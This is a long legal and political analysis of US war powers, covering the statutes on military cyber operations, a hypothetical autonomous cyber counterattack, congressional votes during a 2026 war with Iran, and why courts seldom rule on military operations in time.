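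Most American drone strikes before 2025 did not test the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit, because presidents said that the 2001 authorisation of force covered them. Cyber operations have their own statutes. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2012, Congress affirmed that the military may attack in cyberspace "upon direction by the President", subject to the War Powers Resolution. According to FAS's *Congress Authorizes Offensive Military Action in Cyberspace*, the act's negotiators admitted that they had little precedent to guide them.

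The current version, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, is section 394 of Title 10, the part of the U.S. Code on the armed forces. It requires the secretary of defence to prepare forces for cyber operations and to conduct them "when appropriately authorized to do so". Congress did not say who must authorise them, which leaves room for a presidential order such as NSPM-13. Congress also affirmed that these operations may include ones short of hostilities, and it classed clandestine cyber operations as traditional military activities. That classification keeps most of them out of the stricter rules for covert action, which a president must personally approve. In return, the secretary must brief the defence committees every quarter on the previous quarter's operations.

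Section 395 requires faster notice, but only of "sensitive" operations. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines these as offensive or defensive operations that the armed forces carry out to affect a foreign terrorist group, or a country with which they are either not in hostilities or in hostilities that the government has not publicly acknowledged. At least one listed risk, such as collateral effects, political retaliation, or unwanted detection, must also be medium or high. The secretary can add any other operation that seems important enough.

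The secretary must then notify the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers in writing within 48 hours after the operation. Training exercises to which the affected countries consent are exempt, and so are covert actions, which have separate reporting rules. Section 396 requires a similar 48-hour notice, regardless of the level of risk, when the military uses a cyber tool that one of its departments has approved as a weapon.

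Ravert (2026), in *Emerging Technology and Presidential War Powers*, argues that Congress pushed for a more aggressive cyber strategy while weakening its own oversight. The defence law for 2020 introduced the threshold of medium or high risk, which took many operations out of the 48-hour rule. Ravert is mostly right, though the same law also removed wording that had limited the rule to certain kinds of defensive operation. Ali (2019), in *The Bloody Nose*, argues that Section 395 also leaves oversight of some preparatory operations unchanged, such as those that come before a conventional attack. An agency may therefore get into a foreign network long before it has to tell Congress about an attack there.

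Notifying Congress of an operation does not authorise it, and Congress made that explicit. Section 395 gives no new authority and leaves the War Powers Resolution unchanged, and section 394 does not authorise any specific operation. A committee receives notice after the operation is over and has no vote on it.

This wording may not have its intended effect. The War Powers Resolution also states that it gives the president no new authority to use force. But Ingber shows that the Office of Legal Counsel has treated the resolution's reporting duty and 60-day clock as signs that Congress accepts a president's power to act alone for a while. Executive lawyers could easily treat a notice requirement for cyberattacks the same way, as evidence that Congress expects such attacks to happen.

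### A counterattack that takes three minutes

Suppose that at 3:47 a.m. on Monday, March 1, software at Cyber Command detects an intrusion and, as in Rozenshtein's scenario, disables a foreign country's air defences. It finishes by 3:50. The United States is not fighting that country, and the president did not know about the operation beforehand.

| Provision | Does it apply? | When is notice due? | What could Congress do then? |
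|---|---|---|---|
| War Powers Resolution, consultation | Disputed; the duty covers "every possible instance", and the executive would say there was no time | Before 3:47 a.m. on March 1 | Nothing about this attack |
| War Powers Resolution, hostilities report | Disputed; nobody exchanged fire | March 3 | Pass a law declaring that the clock has started |
| War Powers Resolution, 60-day clock | Only if a hostilities report was due | Deadline for withdrawal on May 2 | Nothing, as there are no forces to withdraw |
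| Section 395, sensitive cyber operation | Almost certainly, because retaliation is likely | March 3 | Question officials in private; limit money or authority for the next attack |
| Section 396, cyber weapon | Yes, if a military department had approved the malware as a weapon | March 3 | The same |
| Section 394, quarterly briefing | Yes | After the quarter ends on March 31 | The same, a month or more later |

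An administration would probably deny that a hostilities report was due. Ravert, drawing on Deeks and the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen, concludes that the Resolution does not reach most offensive cyber operations. But that denial would be hard to defend after an attack on air defences, because governments usually disable them before they bomb. The other country might well expect bombers and fire on American ships or bases. The executive's lawyers said in 1975 that hostilities are imminent when there is a serious risk to American forces from hostile fire. On that definition, Congress could reasonably claim that a report was due by Wednesday morning, even if the malware hurt nobody.

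The statutes also complement each other. Section 395 applies where American forces are not in acknowledged hostilities, so an administration that denies there were hostilities has to notify the committees. If it publicly acknowledges hostilities, it owes Congress a report under the War Powers Resolution. At least one notice would therefore be due within two days, unless the operation was a covert action or someone had rated its risks as low.

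But an administration would accept only notice requirements that apply after the attack. Members of four committees would hear of it first, and they might be unable to discuss it in public. They could support a joint resolution to remove forces from hostilities, but there would be no forces to remove. Just Security's article also warns that if a president denies there are hostilities, the executive may treat such a resolution as defective. Ordinary legislation would be more useful. For example, Congress could forbid software to attack foreign air defences without the president's approval, though the president could veto the bill.

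If the other country fired back, the exchange of fire would meet even the executive's definition of hostilities, and the 60-day deadline would start, but only after the fighting had begun. The Resolution also lists an attack on American forces among the emergencies in which a president may fight without asking Congress. The software would therefore have helped to create the emergency that gave the president this power.

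### Is the gap new?

Autonomy mostly widens a gap in the Resolution's coverage that government lawyers had already opened. In 1975, before modern armed drones existed, they made exchanges of fire the test for hostilities. For Libya, they cited the safety of American forces as one of four reasons the operation didn't count as hostilities, and for the boat strikes it became nearly their whole argument. If danger to Americans is what makes an operation count, one using weapons that need no American nearby will rarely qualify until the enemy hits back. The House committee's definition would cover the same operation, regardless of how autonomous the weapons were.

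The executive's reading also matters more as technology improves, because many campaigns can now last 60 days without putting Americans at risk, which few could in 1975. The separate duty to report sending forces "equipped for combat" abroad may weaken too, because the executive branch takes the phrase to mean forces with crew-served weapons, such as mortars, that need more than one person to operate. Read literally, that test would not cover a unit of armed robots with no crew.

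Speed has played a small part in the debate so far. Ravert lists speed as one reason Congress has trouble overseeing drones and cyber operations, but finds little direct discussion of it as a major concern in the material on cyber oversight. Ravert also counts only four congressional hearings on drone strikes between 2008 and 2017, when President Obama ordered about 500 strikes. None of the bills to restrict the strikes passed.

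Section 395 does seem to raise one new difficulty. The duty to notify Congress depends on an estimate of risk, which for retaliation comes from the plan for the particular operation. If software chooses its own counterattacks, there may be no such plan for each one. Officials might instead rate the whole programme once, when they approve it. If they rated every risk as low and the software then attacked 40 networks, the Pentagon could argue that section 395 required no notice for any of the attacks. Section 396 would still require notice if the tool was an approved weapon. Otherwise the committees might first hear of the attacks at the next quarterly briefing, up to three months after the first attack. They would then have to ask who had made the estimate and whether anyone had checked it since.

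## Was speed what defeated Congress in the Iran war of 2026?

The Iran war is a better test of whether speed defeats Congress than a three-minute cyberattack, which would be over before anyone could tell whether Congress had the votes to stop it. American forces struck first without a vote in Congress, but the bombing, the blockade and the threats of more bombing went on for nine months, and members forced more than a dozen votes on them.

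If Congress failed for lack of time, it should have done better as the months passed and members learned more. If too few members supported withdrawal, or they had no effective way to force it, more time would have led to more roll calls but no withdrawal. Each explanation could also be right about a different stage of the war.

### Two operations before the war

Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, 2025, and people in Washington openly discussed whether the United States would join in. On June 20, Anderson (2025) wrote in *The Law of Going to War With Iran* that the executive branch probably thought President Trump had the legal authority to join. American aircraft struck three Iranian nuclear sites the next day.

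Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, had filed a resolution against such an attack on June 16. But the Senate's fast procedure makes a member wait 10 days after filing to force a vote, and the strikes came after five days. The bombing was already over when the Senate rejected the resolution, 53 to 47, on June 27.

Fisher (2025), in *President's war powers rest on 'uneasy balance' with Congress*, reports that Trump notified the Speaker of the House on June 23, two days after the strikes. His letter described the strikes as limited in scope and purpose, in keeping with the Office of Legal Counsel's test. John Bellinger, a State Department legal adviser under George W. Bush, said it was unclear whether Trump had notified any Democratic leaders. So Congress did lack time in June 2025, though partly because its own law imposes a waiting period.

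Congress then had 36 weeks before the next attack. Harold Koh, who had defended the Libya campaign, told Fisher that Congress should say what it would allow, because the answer could not be a strike on Iran "every six months to two years". Congress found time that year to repeal the 2002 authorisation for war in Iraq, which Trump's first administration had cited when it killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020, but it did not forbid another attack on Iran.

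The Venezuela operation of January 3, 2026 took a few hours but followed months of planning. Trump cited secrecy rather than speed as his reason for not telling Congress beforehand, saying that Congress tends to leak. On January 8, five Senate Republicans joined the Democrats to advance a resolution against further force in Venezuela, by 52 to 47. According to CBS News' *As Iran war nears key 60-day deadline, Congress and Trump face choices*, some of them changed sides after the administration assured them it would not use ground troops. Secretary of State Marco Rubio also agreed to testify.

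On January 14 the Senate set the resolution aside by 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie. Republicans argued that American forces were no longer in hostilities in Venezuela, so the resolution did not qualify for the fast procedure. The operation was so short that it left no time for a vote, and Republicans then cited its end as a reason not to hold one. But the senators who switched had enough time, and they switched as part of a bargain that got them something in return.

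### The votes on Iran

The war began on February 28. Trump reported it to Congress on March 2, so the 60-day clock ran out on May 1. He had first predicted a war of four to five weeks, and the main bombing did stop after 38 days, with a ceasefire on April 7 and 8. These were the closest or most important votes:

| Date in 2026 | Days since the war began | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 16 | 47 | House, concurrent resolution | Failed, 213–214 |
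| April 30 | 61 | Senate, joint resolution | Failed, 47–50 |
| May 19 | 80 | Senate, first step on a joint resolution | Passed, 50–47 |
| June 3 | 95 | House, concurrent resolution | Adopted, 215–208 |
| June 23 | 115 | Senate, the same concurrent resolution | Adopted, 50–48 |
| July 23 | 145 | House, second concurrent resolution | Adopted, 214–208 |
| September 15 | 199 | House, third concurrent resolution | Adopted, 220–204 |
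| September 24 | 208 | Senate, a concurrent resolution from the House | Failed, 49–50 |
| November 19 | 264 | Senate, a concurrent resolution from the House | Failed, 48–51 |

Up to June, time seems to have helped the war's opponents. Anderson (2026), in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, attributes the shift in their favor to the war's growing unpopularity, the missed deadline, and primaries in which challengers backed by Trump beat sitting Republicans. House leaders postponed a vote on May 20, apparently because they expected to lose it, and they lost it two weeks later.

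With the Senate's vote on June 23, both chambers had for the first time adopted a resolution under the 1973 law directing a president to remove forces from hostilities, according to *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026). The Yemen measure of 2019 directed the same thing, but it was a joint resolution, and Trump vetoed it. Trump called the June vote "poorly timed and meaningless" and did not withdraw the forces.

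The events that followed are strong evidence that Congress needed more than time. CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate* describes a "testy" lunch the following day, at which Trump criticised the Republican senators who had voted for the resolution. Several Republicans then changed their votes, and the joint resolution that had advanced in May failed. Within days of approving the version that the White House could ignore, the Senate had rejected the one that would have had the force of law if enacted.

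Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump’s Iran War and Prevent the Next One* recounts that in July Trump declared the ceasefire over, reinstated the blockade and resumed bombing. Roll Call's *Resolution calling on Trump to end Iran war approved in House* (2026) reports that the House voted against the war again on July 23, days after four American troops in the region died. Four Republicans voted with the Democrats, as in June. ABC7's *House votes for a third time to end the Iran war* (2026) describes the third vote, in September, as similar to the earlier ones despite a wider margin.

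On November 3, voters who named the war among their main concerns gave the Democrats control of both chambers starting in January. Sixteen days later the outgoing Senate voted on Iran again, and the resolution got two fewer votes than in June. By then senators had seen nine months of war and an election result. Chris Murphy of Connecticut, who supported the resolution, was absent after a stroke, but his vote would not have changed the outcome.

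### The administration's legal case

The administration relied first on the president's own constitutional power. A forecast of four to five weeks of fighting fits the Office of Legal Counsel's test of nature, scope and duration better than one of nine months.

The 60-day clock was harder to explain away, because the administration accepted that hostilities had begun on February 28. Rimmer reports in *Trump is supposed to get Congress' approval* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators on April 30 that the clock "pauses or stops" in a ceasefire. Trump went further in a letter the next day, writing that there had been no exchange of fire since April 7 and that the hostilities had therefore "terminated".

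By April 7, 36 of the 60 days had passed. If the ceasefire only paused the clock, the remaining 24 days started to run on May 4, when American and Iranian forces exchanged fire in the Strait of Hormuz, and would have run out on May 28 if the fighting continued. But if the hostilities ended on April 7, new fighting would start a new 60-day clock. The letter used this version, which gave the president more time.

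The argument has some merit. The statute has no rule for fighting that stops and starts, and a president who really ended a war after five weeks would hardly be breaking the law on day 60. The State Department made a similar argument about Somalia in 1993, and President Biden treated rounds of strikes on militias in Iraq and Syria as separate operations. The administration could also cite Reagan's tanker escorts as a precedent for Project Freedom, its naval mission in the strait, which Rubio called defensive because there would be "no shooting unless we're shot at first".

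*Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (Anderson, 2026) nevertheless shows why the argument is weak for Iran. The 1973 law also covers imminent hostilities, and American forces remained at serious risk of hostile fire throughout the ceasefire. The US Navy began blockading Iranian ports on April 13 and disabled a ship's engine with gunfire on April 19. Trump kept threatening to resume the bombing. In the first two days of Project Freedom, Iranian forces reportedly attacked American forces more than 10 times.

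The administration also used the ceasefire inconsistently. It treated the blockade and Project Freedom as new operations with their own deadlines, but apparently as part of the same war when it came to reporting to Congress. If they were new operations, each required a new report within 48 hours, and Anderson found no public sign of one. A 2023 amendment requires a report after any attack or hostilities involving American forces that Congress has not authorised, even defensive ones.

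Some Democrats thought the argument about the clock was irrelevant. Senator Adam Schiff told Rimmer that the war was illegal from its first day, because Iran had neither attacked nor been about to attack. On that view, Trump was never entitled to the 60 days.

The White House had a stronger case on the June resolution. It said the resolution had no legal force because it never went to the president, and most lawyers agree that this probably follows from *Chadha*. It also said the resolution passed only because two Republicans were absent. That is probably right, since two more noes would have produced a tie, which defeats a measure. But the absences do not affect the resolution's validity, because the Senate decides by the votes of those present.

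The resolution may still matter in law. Anderson points out that the executive branch bases its claim to broad war powers on two centuries in which Congress supposedly accepted what presidents did. The vote of both chambers against this war is direct evidence that Congress did not accept it, and it moves the president towards the weakest of Justice Jackson's three positions. But a court would have to act on that argument, and the resolution itself did not bring any troops home.

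### Why a majority could not end the war

In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue that party loyalty has largely replaced loyalty to one's branch of government. James Madison expected members of Congress to defend its powers because their own ambitions depended on those powers. But parties soon formed, and members' prospects came to depend more on their party. On this theory, a congressional majority checks a president of the other party but tends to leave its own party's president alone.

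The Senate's Iran votes split largely along party lines. On June 23, counting the independents with the Democrats, 46 Democrats voted to stop the war and 47 Republicans voted to let it continue. Only five of the 98 senators voting crossed over, four Republicans and one Democrat, John Fetterman of Pennsylvania. In November, four of 99 did. Representative Tom Cole, the Republican chair of the House Appropriations Committee, said in December that he would not support any limit the president opposed, according to Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats to present proposal to end Iran war funding* (2026).

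Before the deadline, Republicans had sounded more independent. Senator John Curtis of Utah wrote in April that he would not support military action beyond 60 days without a vote of Congress, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri said the statute needed to be followed. Neither was among the four Republicans who voted for the June resolution. Curtis and Hawley may have believed the ceasefire had ended the hostilities, but accepting that argument also spared them a fight with Trump. Senator Susan Collins of Maine did change her vote on April 30, citing the 60-day deadline as a reason.

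Fear of Trump's voters can't be the whole explanation. Murray reports in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran* that Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana lost his primary in the spring after Trump endorsed an opponent. Cassidy voted against the war in June, when he no longer had a nomination to protect, but he opposed similar resolutions in September and November. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, supported the September resolution but opposed the November one, telling CBS News that it was "just a statement from Congress" and that he had already made that statement.

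Tillis was describing a real defect in the available measures. In the House, members can force a vote on a concurrent resolution, which probably doesn't bind the president. The fast procedure for joint resolutions, which can bind him, exists only in the Senate. A joint resolution therefore also needed the cooperation of House leaders who supported the war. Zengerle (2026), in *Congress has backed Iran war powers resolutions. Now what?*, adds that everyone expected Trump to veto a joint resolution if both chambers passed one. He never had to, because no joint resolution on Iran reached his desk.

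Party loyalty and the veto reinforced each other. With 98 senators voting, an override needs 66. The 46 Democrats who opposed the war in June would have needed 20 of the 51 Republicans present to join them, and only four had. In the House, the best result for the war's opponents was 220 votes out of 424, 63 short of two thirds. If the June resolution had been binding, the same votes would have ended American participation on day 115. A Congress with weaker parties might have overridden a veto. Another month of debate would probably not have changed either party loyalty or the veto.

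Members also worried about forces already in the field. *Democrats' Plan to End Funding for Iran War* (Kelly, 2026) describes the difficulty of paying for the defence of American troops without also paying for attacks on Iran. The worry is reasonable, and all the main proposals made an exception for self-defence. But an administration can interpret that exception very broadly. Republican Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana called a proposed ban on offensive operations "a fiction", because the administration had classified all its actions against Iran as defensive.

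An analysis in *War on the Rocks*, which Lebanon24 summarised in Arabic, suggests that a deeper cause was Congress's commitment to American dominance abroad. Congress resists presidents who want to bring forces home from places like South Korea and Germany, but tolerates those who use force against a shared enemy. Leading Democrats had also called for toughness towards Iran, which may explain why some of them objected more to Trump's methods than to his aim. But party explains the voting better than this commitment does. By the analysis's own count, 73 of the 89 war powers resolutions introduced since 1983 date from Trump's two terms, although other presidents also used force without authorisation.

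### Where Congress ran short of time

Some members did miss a deadline. A bill authorising the war had to be introduced by April 1 to qualify for the 1973 law's fast route to a vote. Senator Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, announced her plan for an authorisation with limits on April 30, and Senate leaders later refused to treat it as eligible. Congress left for a week's recess the day before the 60-day deadline.

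Congress had time to act but did not use it. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said that he was not hearing demand among Republicans for a vote on authorisation. Not voting was safer for many of them, because a vote for the war would have made them share the blame for it and a vote against would have angered Trump. The 1973 law is meant to end a war if Congress does nothing, but after May 1 inaction let this one continue, because the president said that the law's clock had already stopped.

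Congress had another chance when government funding was due to run out on December 11, because Republicans needed Democratic votes in the Senate to pass a stopgap bill. Senators Tammy Duckworth, Kaine and Jeff Merkley wanted the bill to bar spending on using force against Iran until Congress authorised it. Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats push plan to condition supplemental defense funds* (2026) reports that in return Duckworth was open to providing $48 billion to replace munitions, while the administration wanted roughly $70 billion.

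In early December the two sides seemed close to a deal. Kennedy told Jewish Insider that they were 90 per cent of the way there and waiting to hear from the White House (*Congressional Republicans receptive to a deal with Dems*, 2026). But he said that ending money for the blockade was a "nonstarter" and that Democrats had dropped the demand. Representative Rosa DeLauro, due to take over the House Appropriations Committee, doubted that a shutdown was worth threatening, since closing the government "does not end the war" (Rainey, *Dems Prepare Government Funding Plan That Restricts Iran War*, 2026).

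The new Congress will test Levinson and Pildes's theory, which predicts more resistance once the other party controls Congress. The precedent from the Iraq war is discouraging. Democrats won both chambers in 2006 largely because of that war, passed a bill with a timetable for withdrawal, and could not override President Bush's veto. Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, expects a similar obstacle because the incoming majorities are too small to overcome a filibuster or a veto on their own.

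### What speed may have contributed

Secrecy helps explain why Congress did not vote before the first strikes, since a public debate might have revealed the date to Iran. Speed explains less, because although planners may have rushed their final checks on targets, American and Israeli officials described months of planning, and the military build-up was visible for weeks while talks with Iran went on. Trump chose the date, and no attack forced him to act. Congress had also known since the previous June that he was willing to bomb Iran without asking it first.

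Acting first also changed what later votes were about. In February the question would have been whether to attack Iran. By May, members also had to consider whether to leave merchant ships unprotected in the Strait of Hormuz, and by July whether to withdraw just after Americans had died. A member who would have voted against starting the war could reasonably hesitate over the later questions. This is the most persuasive link between the war's opening and the nine months that followed, although forces that arrived slowly would have created the same problem.

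AI may have helped in a less obvious way, because faster targeting makes it easier to finish a large campaign within the 60-day deadline. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, so the main bombing ended more than three weeks before the deadline. If the same campaign had taken 78 days, as Kosovo did, Trump could not have said on May 1 that the shooting had stopped. But the software did not produce the ceasefire, which depended on negotiations and could have come at any pace of bombing.

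The war suggests that the speed of AI may help a president gain an early advantage over Congress, and that party loyalty, the veto and disputed law then preserve that advantage. It is weaker evidence about operations that achieve their aim at once, because Congress had nine months to respond only after the first 38 days of bombing failed to settle the matter.

Short operations are also common. Just Security examined nearly 40 reports of hostilities that presidents had justified as protecting Americans or responding to a threat, and found that 30 of the operations ended within one or two days. Many were rescues or evacuations that Congress would probably have supported. The concern is that AI could let presidents finish larger attacks just as quickly, doing in two days what used to take two months.

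Some planners may have wanted such an attack on Iran. *Is Trump About to Restart the Iran War?*, an HR NEWS newsletter that relies on a report by Middle East Eye, says that Senator Murphy described a briefing on October 28 about a "short-duration plan" to restart the war and called the plan insane. The account is second-hand, and Murphy was speaking six days before an election. If the account is accurate, at least one senator knew of the plan in advance, so it was not completely secret. But a campaign of a few days could have ended before the Senate's 10-day wait for a vote on a new resolution was over.

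## Why do courts usually rule after the fact, and when do they rule in time?

A short campaign could end during the Senate's 10-day wait, but judges have no such wait and can issue an order within hours of receiving a complaint. On July 25, 1973, in a suit filed that spring, Judge Orrin Judd ordered the government to stop bombing Cambodia. An appeals court suspended his order two days later. On August 4 Justice William Douglas, acting alone, revived it, and the rest of the Supreme Court overruled him the same day. All three levels of the federal courts had acted in the space of 11 days. The bombing went on until August 15, when Congress's funding ban took effect.

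Since then no court has stopped a president's military operation. The main obstacle is justiciability, the rules that decide whether a court may hear a case. Garcia (2012), in *War Powers Litigation Initiated by Members of Congress*, counted eight suits that members had brought since 1973, none of which led to a decision on whether the president had needed Congress's permission.

### Ripeness

Courts will not rule on a dispute that may never arise, which they call unripe. In late 1990, 53 representatives and one senator asked a judge to stop President George H. W. Bush from attacking Iraqi forces in Kuwait without a vote of Congress. In *Dellums v. Bush*, Judge Harold Greene agreed with much of their argument. He wrote that an attack by several hundred thousand troops would clearly be a war, and that a court could in principle forbid a war that Congress had not authorised.

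But on December 13 he dismissed the case as unripe, because the plaintiffs were only about 10 per cent of Congress rather than a majority, and because it was not certain that Bush would attack. Such certainty is very hard to establish in time, since a president can keep his options open until the aircraft take off. Congress authorised the war in January, days before it began.

The timing was even tighter in *Doe v. Bush* (2003), which soldiers, their parents and 12 representatives brought to prevent the invasion of Iraq. A trial judge dismissed the suit on February 24, and an appeals court ruled 17 days later, finding it "impossible to say yet" whether the president would exceed the authority that Congress had given him in 2002. On March 18, the day before the invasion began, the appeals court refused the plaintiffs' request to reconsider, although it noted that some of the uncertainties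 had gone.

The plaintiffs had a weak case because Congress had voted for force five months earlier. Still, the judges kept pace with the crisis. They declined to rule because of their view of what a court should decide, so a faster court with the same view would also have declined.

### Standing

A plaintiff also needs standing, which means a concrete personal injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court held that members of Congress lacked standing to challenge a law that let the president cancel individual items of spending. The members said the law weakened their votes, but the Court found this injury too abstract and widely shared. A year later the Court struck down the same law in a suit by New York City and a group of potato growers, who had lost money or tax benefits.

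*Raines* largely closed the courts to members of Congress who oppose a war. In *Campbell v. Clinton*, 26 representatives challenged the bombing of Yugoslavia. The trial judge ruled against them two days before the bombing stopped. He said the result might have been different if Congress had ordered a withdrawal and Clinton had refused, but Congress had sent "distinctly mixed messages" with its votes. In February 2000, more than eight months after the campaign ended, an appeals court agreed that the members lacked standing. It reasoned that Congress could have passed a law forbidding the campaign, cut off its funding, or impeached the president.

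But because of the veto, a bare majority can seldom forbid a war on its own. *Dellums* was more generous and would have let a majority sue. The best argument for the stricter rule is that judges should not give the losing side of a vote in Congress a second chance, and in 1999 the House had voted down a withdrawal.

### Political questions

Judges may also decide that the Constitution leaves an issue to Congress and the president. *Litigating War* (Smith, 2019) sets out the Supreme Court's test from *Baker v. Carr* (1962), which lists six signs of such a "political question". They include the lack of a workable legal standard and the risk that branches will embarrass the country by contradicting one another. But the Court warned in *Baker* that not every case touching foreign relations is outside judges' authority.

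The judges in *Campbell* disagreed about whether war passes this test. Judge Laurence Silberman thought "hostilities" was too imprecise a word for courts to apply. Judge David Tatel replied that courts had recognised wars since the eighteenth century, and could surely decide whether more than 20,000 flights over Yugoslavia amounted to one. Tatel's argument is better for a campaign of that size, but Silberman's is stronger for small or secret operations, where the basic facts are in dispute. In a 1982 case about American advisers in El Salvador, the trial judge said she lacked the resources to find out exactly when they had entered hostilities. Another judge thought covert action in Nicaragua would be even harder to investigate. A secret operation run by software would probably be harder than either.

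The three judges in *Campbell* agreed on the result but wrote four opinions, which suggests they were more certain of the outcome than of the reason for it. Ruhl calls the broader pattern a judicial retreat, which seems fair, since the Supreme Court was willing to rule on the president's order to capture ships in 1804.

Courts may now dismiss suits even from people with a concrete loss. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan that officials had linked to chemical weapons. Its owners denied the link and sued, but in 2010 the appeals court in Washington dismissed their case as a political question.

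### Mootness

Once an operation ends, the case may be moot because a court can no longer change anything. The suit over the invasion of Grenada failed on appeal largely for this reason. A suit by 110 representatives over the tanker escorts in the Persian Gulf also failed on appeal as moot after Iran and Iraq agreed to a ceasefire.

Courts make an exception for disputes that are likely to recur but end before a court can fully review them. In a 2016 dispute about government contracts, the Supreme Court treated two years as too short for full review. By that standard, almost every modern American air campaign would qualify.

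The appeals court in Washington has been less generous in cases about war. In the Grenada case, it held that wars without congressional approval do not inherently escape review. Judge Raymond Randolph relied on this in *Campbell*, adding that Clinton was the first president who had arguably broken the 60-day limit, so the violation might not recur. The plaintiffs themselves had said that most American attacks would end within 60 days. That prediction was reasonable in 2000 but is much less convincing after Libya, the boat strikes and the Iran war.

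These rules leave very little time to sue over a short operation. Suppose the president secretly orders a two-day strike. The day before it starts, nobody outside the government knows enough to sue, and a judge would probably find the case unripe anyway. The day after it ends, the case is moot unless the exception applies. In between, opponents have 48 hours to find a plaintiff with standing, file a complaint and persuade a judge that the dispute is not political. A three-minute operation would eliminate that 48-hour window, but no plaintiff has ever used such a window to stop an operation.

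Two suits over one target show how the rules can work in sequence. In 2010 the father of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American cleric in Yemen, asked a judge to stop the government from killing his son. The judge held that the father lacked standing and that the case raised political questions. A drone strike killed al-Awlaki nine months later. In a second suit, for damages, another judge said in 2014 that courts could hear such a claim but found that the law provided no remedy.

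### The suit over the Iran war

The war with Iran lasted long enough to give courts time to rule while it was under way. On September 24, 2026, the war's 208th day, the advocacy group National Iranian American Council (NIAC) Action sued President Trump in Washington. The suit argues that the war violates the constitutional clause giving Congress the power to declare war, according to *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War* (Hurowitz, 2026).

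The group bases its standing on harm to its members' families. According to Truthout, the complaint describes eight Iranian Americans whose relatives have been killed, injured or endangered by the war. One has a grandmother in Tehran who could not leave her home during the bombing because she depends on an oxygen machine. These harms are far more concrete than a legislator's lost vote. But an association must normally show that one of its own members could sue, and most of these injuries happened to relatives abroad. The al-Awlaki ruling is a discouraging precedent, because even the father of an American citizen failed to establish standing.

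Reports differ on what the group wants. Truthout says the group asked the court to halt the war. Scripps News says the group at first sought only a declaration that the war was unlawful, not an injunction, or order, to stop it. RadarOnline's *Trump's 'Annihilate Iran' Threat Comes Back to Haunt Him in Explosive Lawsuit* (2026), which draws on the complaint, lists a declaration, legal costs and any further relief the court thinks proper. A judge may find a declaration easier to grant because it does not directly command the armed forces. It would work only if the president obeyed it, and according to the complaint, ignoring a judgment would be an impeachable offence.

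The June resolution, in which both chambers told Trump to withdraw, gives the group an argument that earlier plaintiffs lacked. In the El Salvador case of 1982, the judge said that if Congress passed a resolution requiring withdrawal and the president disregarded it, there would be a "constitutional impasse" fit for a court. That is close to what happened in 2026. But she wrote before *Chadha*, and after it the judge in the tanker case spoke of Congress having "enacted" legislation, which suggests a measure with the force of law. The government can also argue that Congress sent mixed messages, because the Senate rejected a different resolution on the day NIAC Action sued and another in November.

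The House would probably be a stronger plaintiff than any of its members, since judges in earlier cases noted that the members suing had no authority to speak for their chamber. Common Dreams' *As Trump Ignores War Powers Votes, Groups Urge Congress to Sue* reports that in July Representative Gregory Meeks introduced a resolution requiring the Speaker, Mike Johnson, who supported the war, to go to court. Representative John Larson promised a suit of his own (*‘We Must Cut Off Funding’*, Larson's office, 2026), but *Raines* would be an obstacle for an individual member. Common Dreams' *'We Are in a Constitutional Crisis'* reports that NIAC Action was still urging Congress to sue in early September, three weeks before the group sued on its own. The Democratic majority that takes over in January could authorise a suit by the House.

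By early December there was no public report of a ruling in the NIAC Action case. Unless a judge sets a shorter deadline, federal rules normally give the government 60 days to answer a complaint, which is as long as the War Powers Resolution allows an unauthorised war to continue.

### When courts acted within days or weeks

President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills on April 8, 1952, to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The companies' lawyers went to a judge's home that night. The next day, one judge refused to intervene, but another ruled against the seizure on April 29. The Supreme Court heard the case in May. On June 2, 55 days after the seizure began, the Court held it unlawful, and Truman returned the mills at once.

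Truman had claimed an emergency and pointed to the Korean War, yet the justices did not treat the case as a political question. The companies had lost control of their property inside the United States, and the government could return it. Nobody asked the Court to decide whether Truman could fight in Korea, although Congress had not authorised that war either.

The courts moved faster still over the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that *The New York Times* began to publish on June 13, 1971. The government sued on June 15 and got a temporary order against publication the same day. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers on June 30. Justice John Harlan, who dissented, called the pace "almost irresponsibly feverish". The executive needed a judge's help because officials could not lawfully stop publication themselves, whereas a president can order an air strike without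 asking a court.

Two cases from 2025 show how much a few hours can matter. In March, President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 against alleged members of a Venezuelan gang. The Act allows the government to deport enemy nationals during a war or invasion. Lawyers sued before the government had published the order, and Judge James Boasberg held a hearing on the afternoon of March 15. Two planes took off during the hearing. At about 6:45 p.m., Boasberg told the government to turn back any planes carrying people deported under the Act. The two planes flew on to El Salvador, and a third left after his written order. The government later argued that the first two were already outside American territory and that the third carried people it was deporting under other laws.

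The Supreme Court lifted Boasberg's order on April 7, ruling that the detainees should have sued where the government was holding them, but it also said they must have a chance to challenge their removal. On April 16, lawyers for detainees held in Texas sued there. Two days later, buses were taking men toward an airport. Shortly before 1 a.m. on April 19, the Court ordered the government not to deport them, and they stayed in the United States.

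The justices explained in May that they had acted quickly because the government had said in another case that it could not bring back a man it had mistakenly deported to a Salvadoran prison. A claim that an act is irreversible can therefore help the people trying to stop it, if they reach a judge beforehand. That help came too late for the Venezuelans on the March flights, who spent four months in the same prison until a prisoner exchange freed them.

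### Tariffs and a company the Pentagon blacklisted

Courts took longer over the tariffs that Trump imposed in 2025 under a 1977 emergency powers law. He announced the broadest of them on April 2, and a trade court ruled them unlawful on May 28. That took 56 days, about as long as the whole steel case. But an appeals court let the government keep collecting the tariffs, and the Supreme Court did not strike them down until February 20, 2026.

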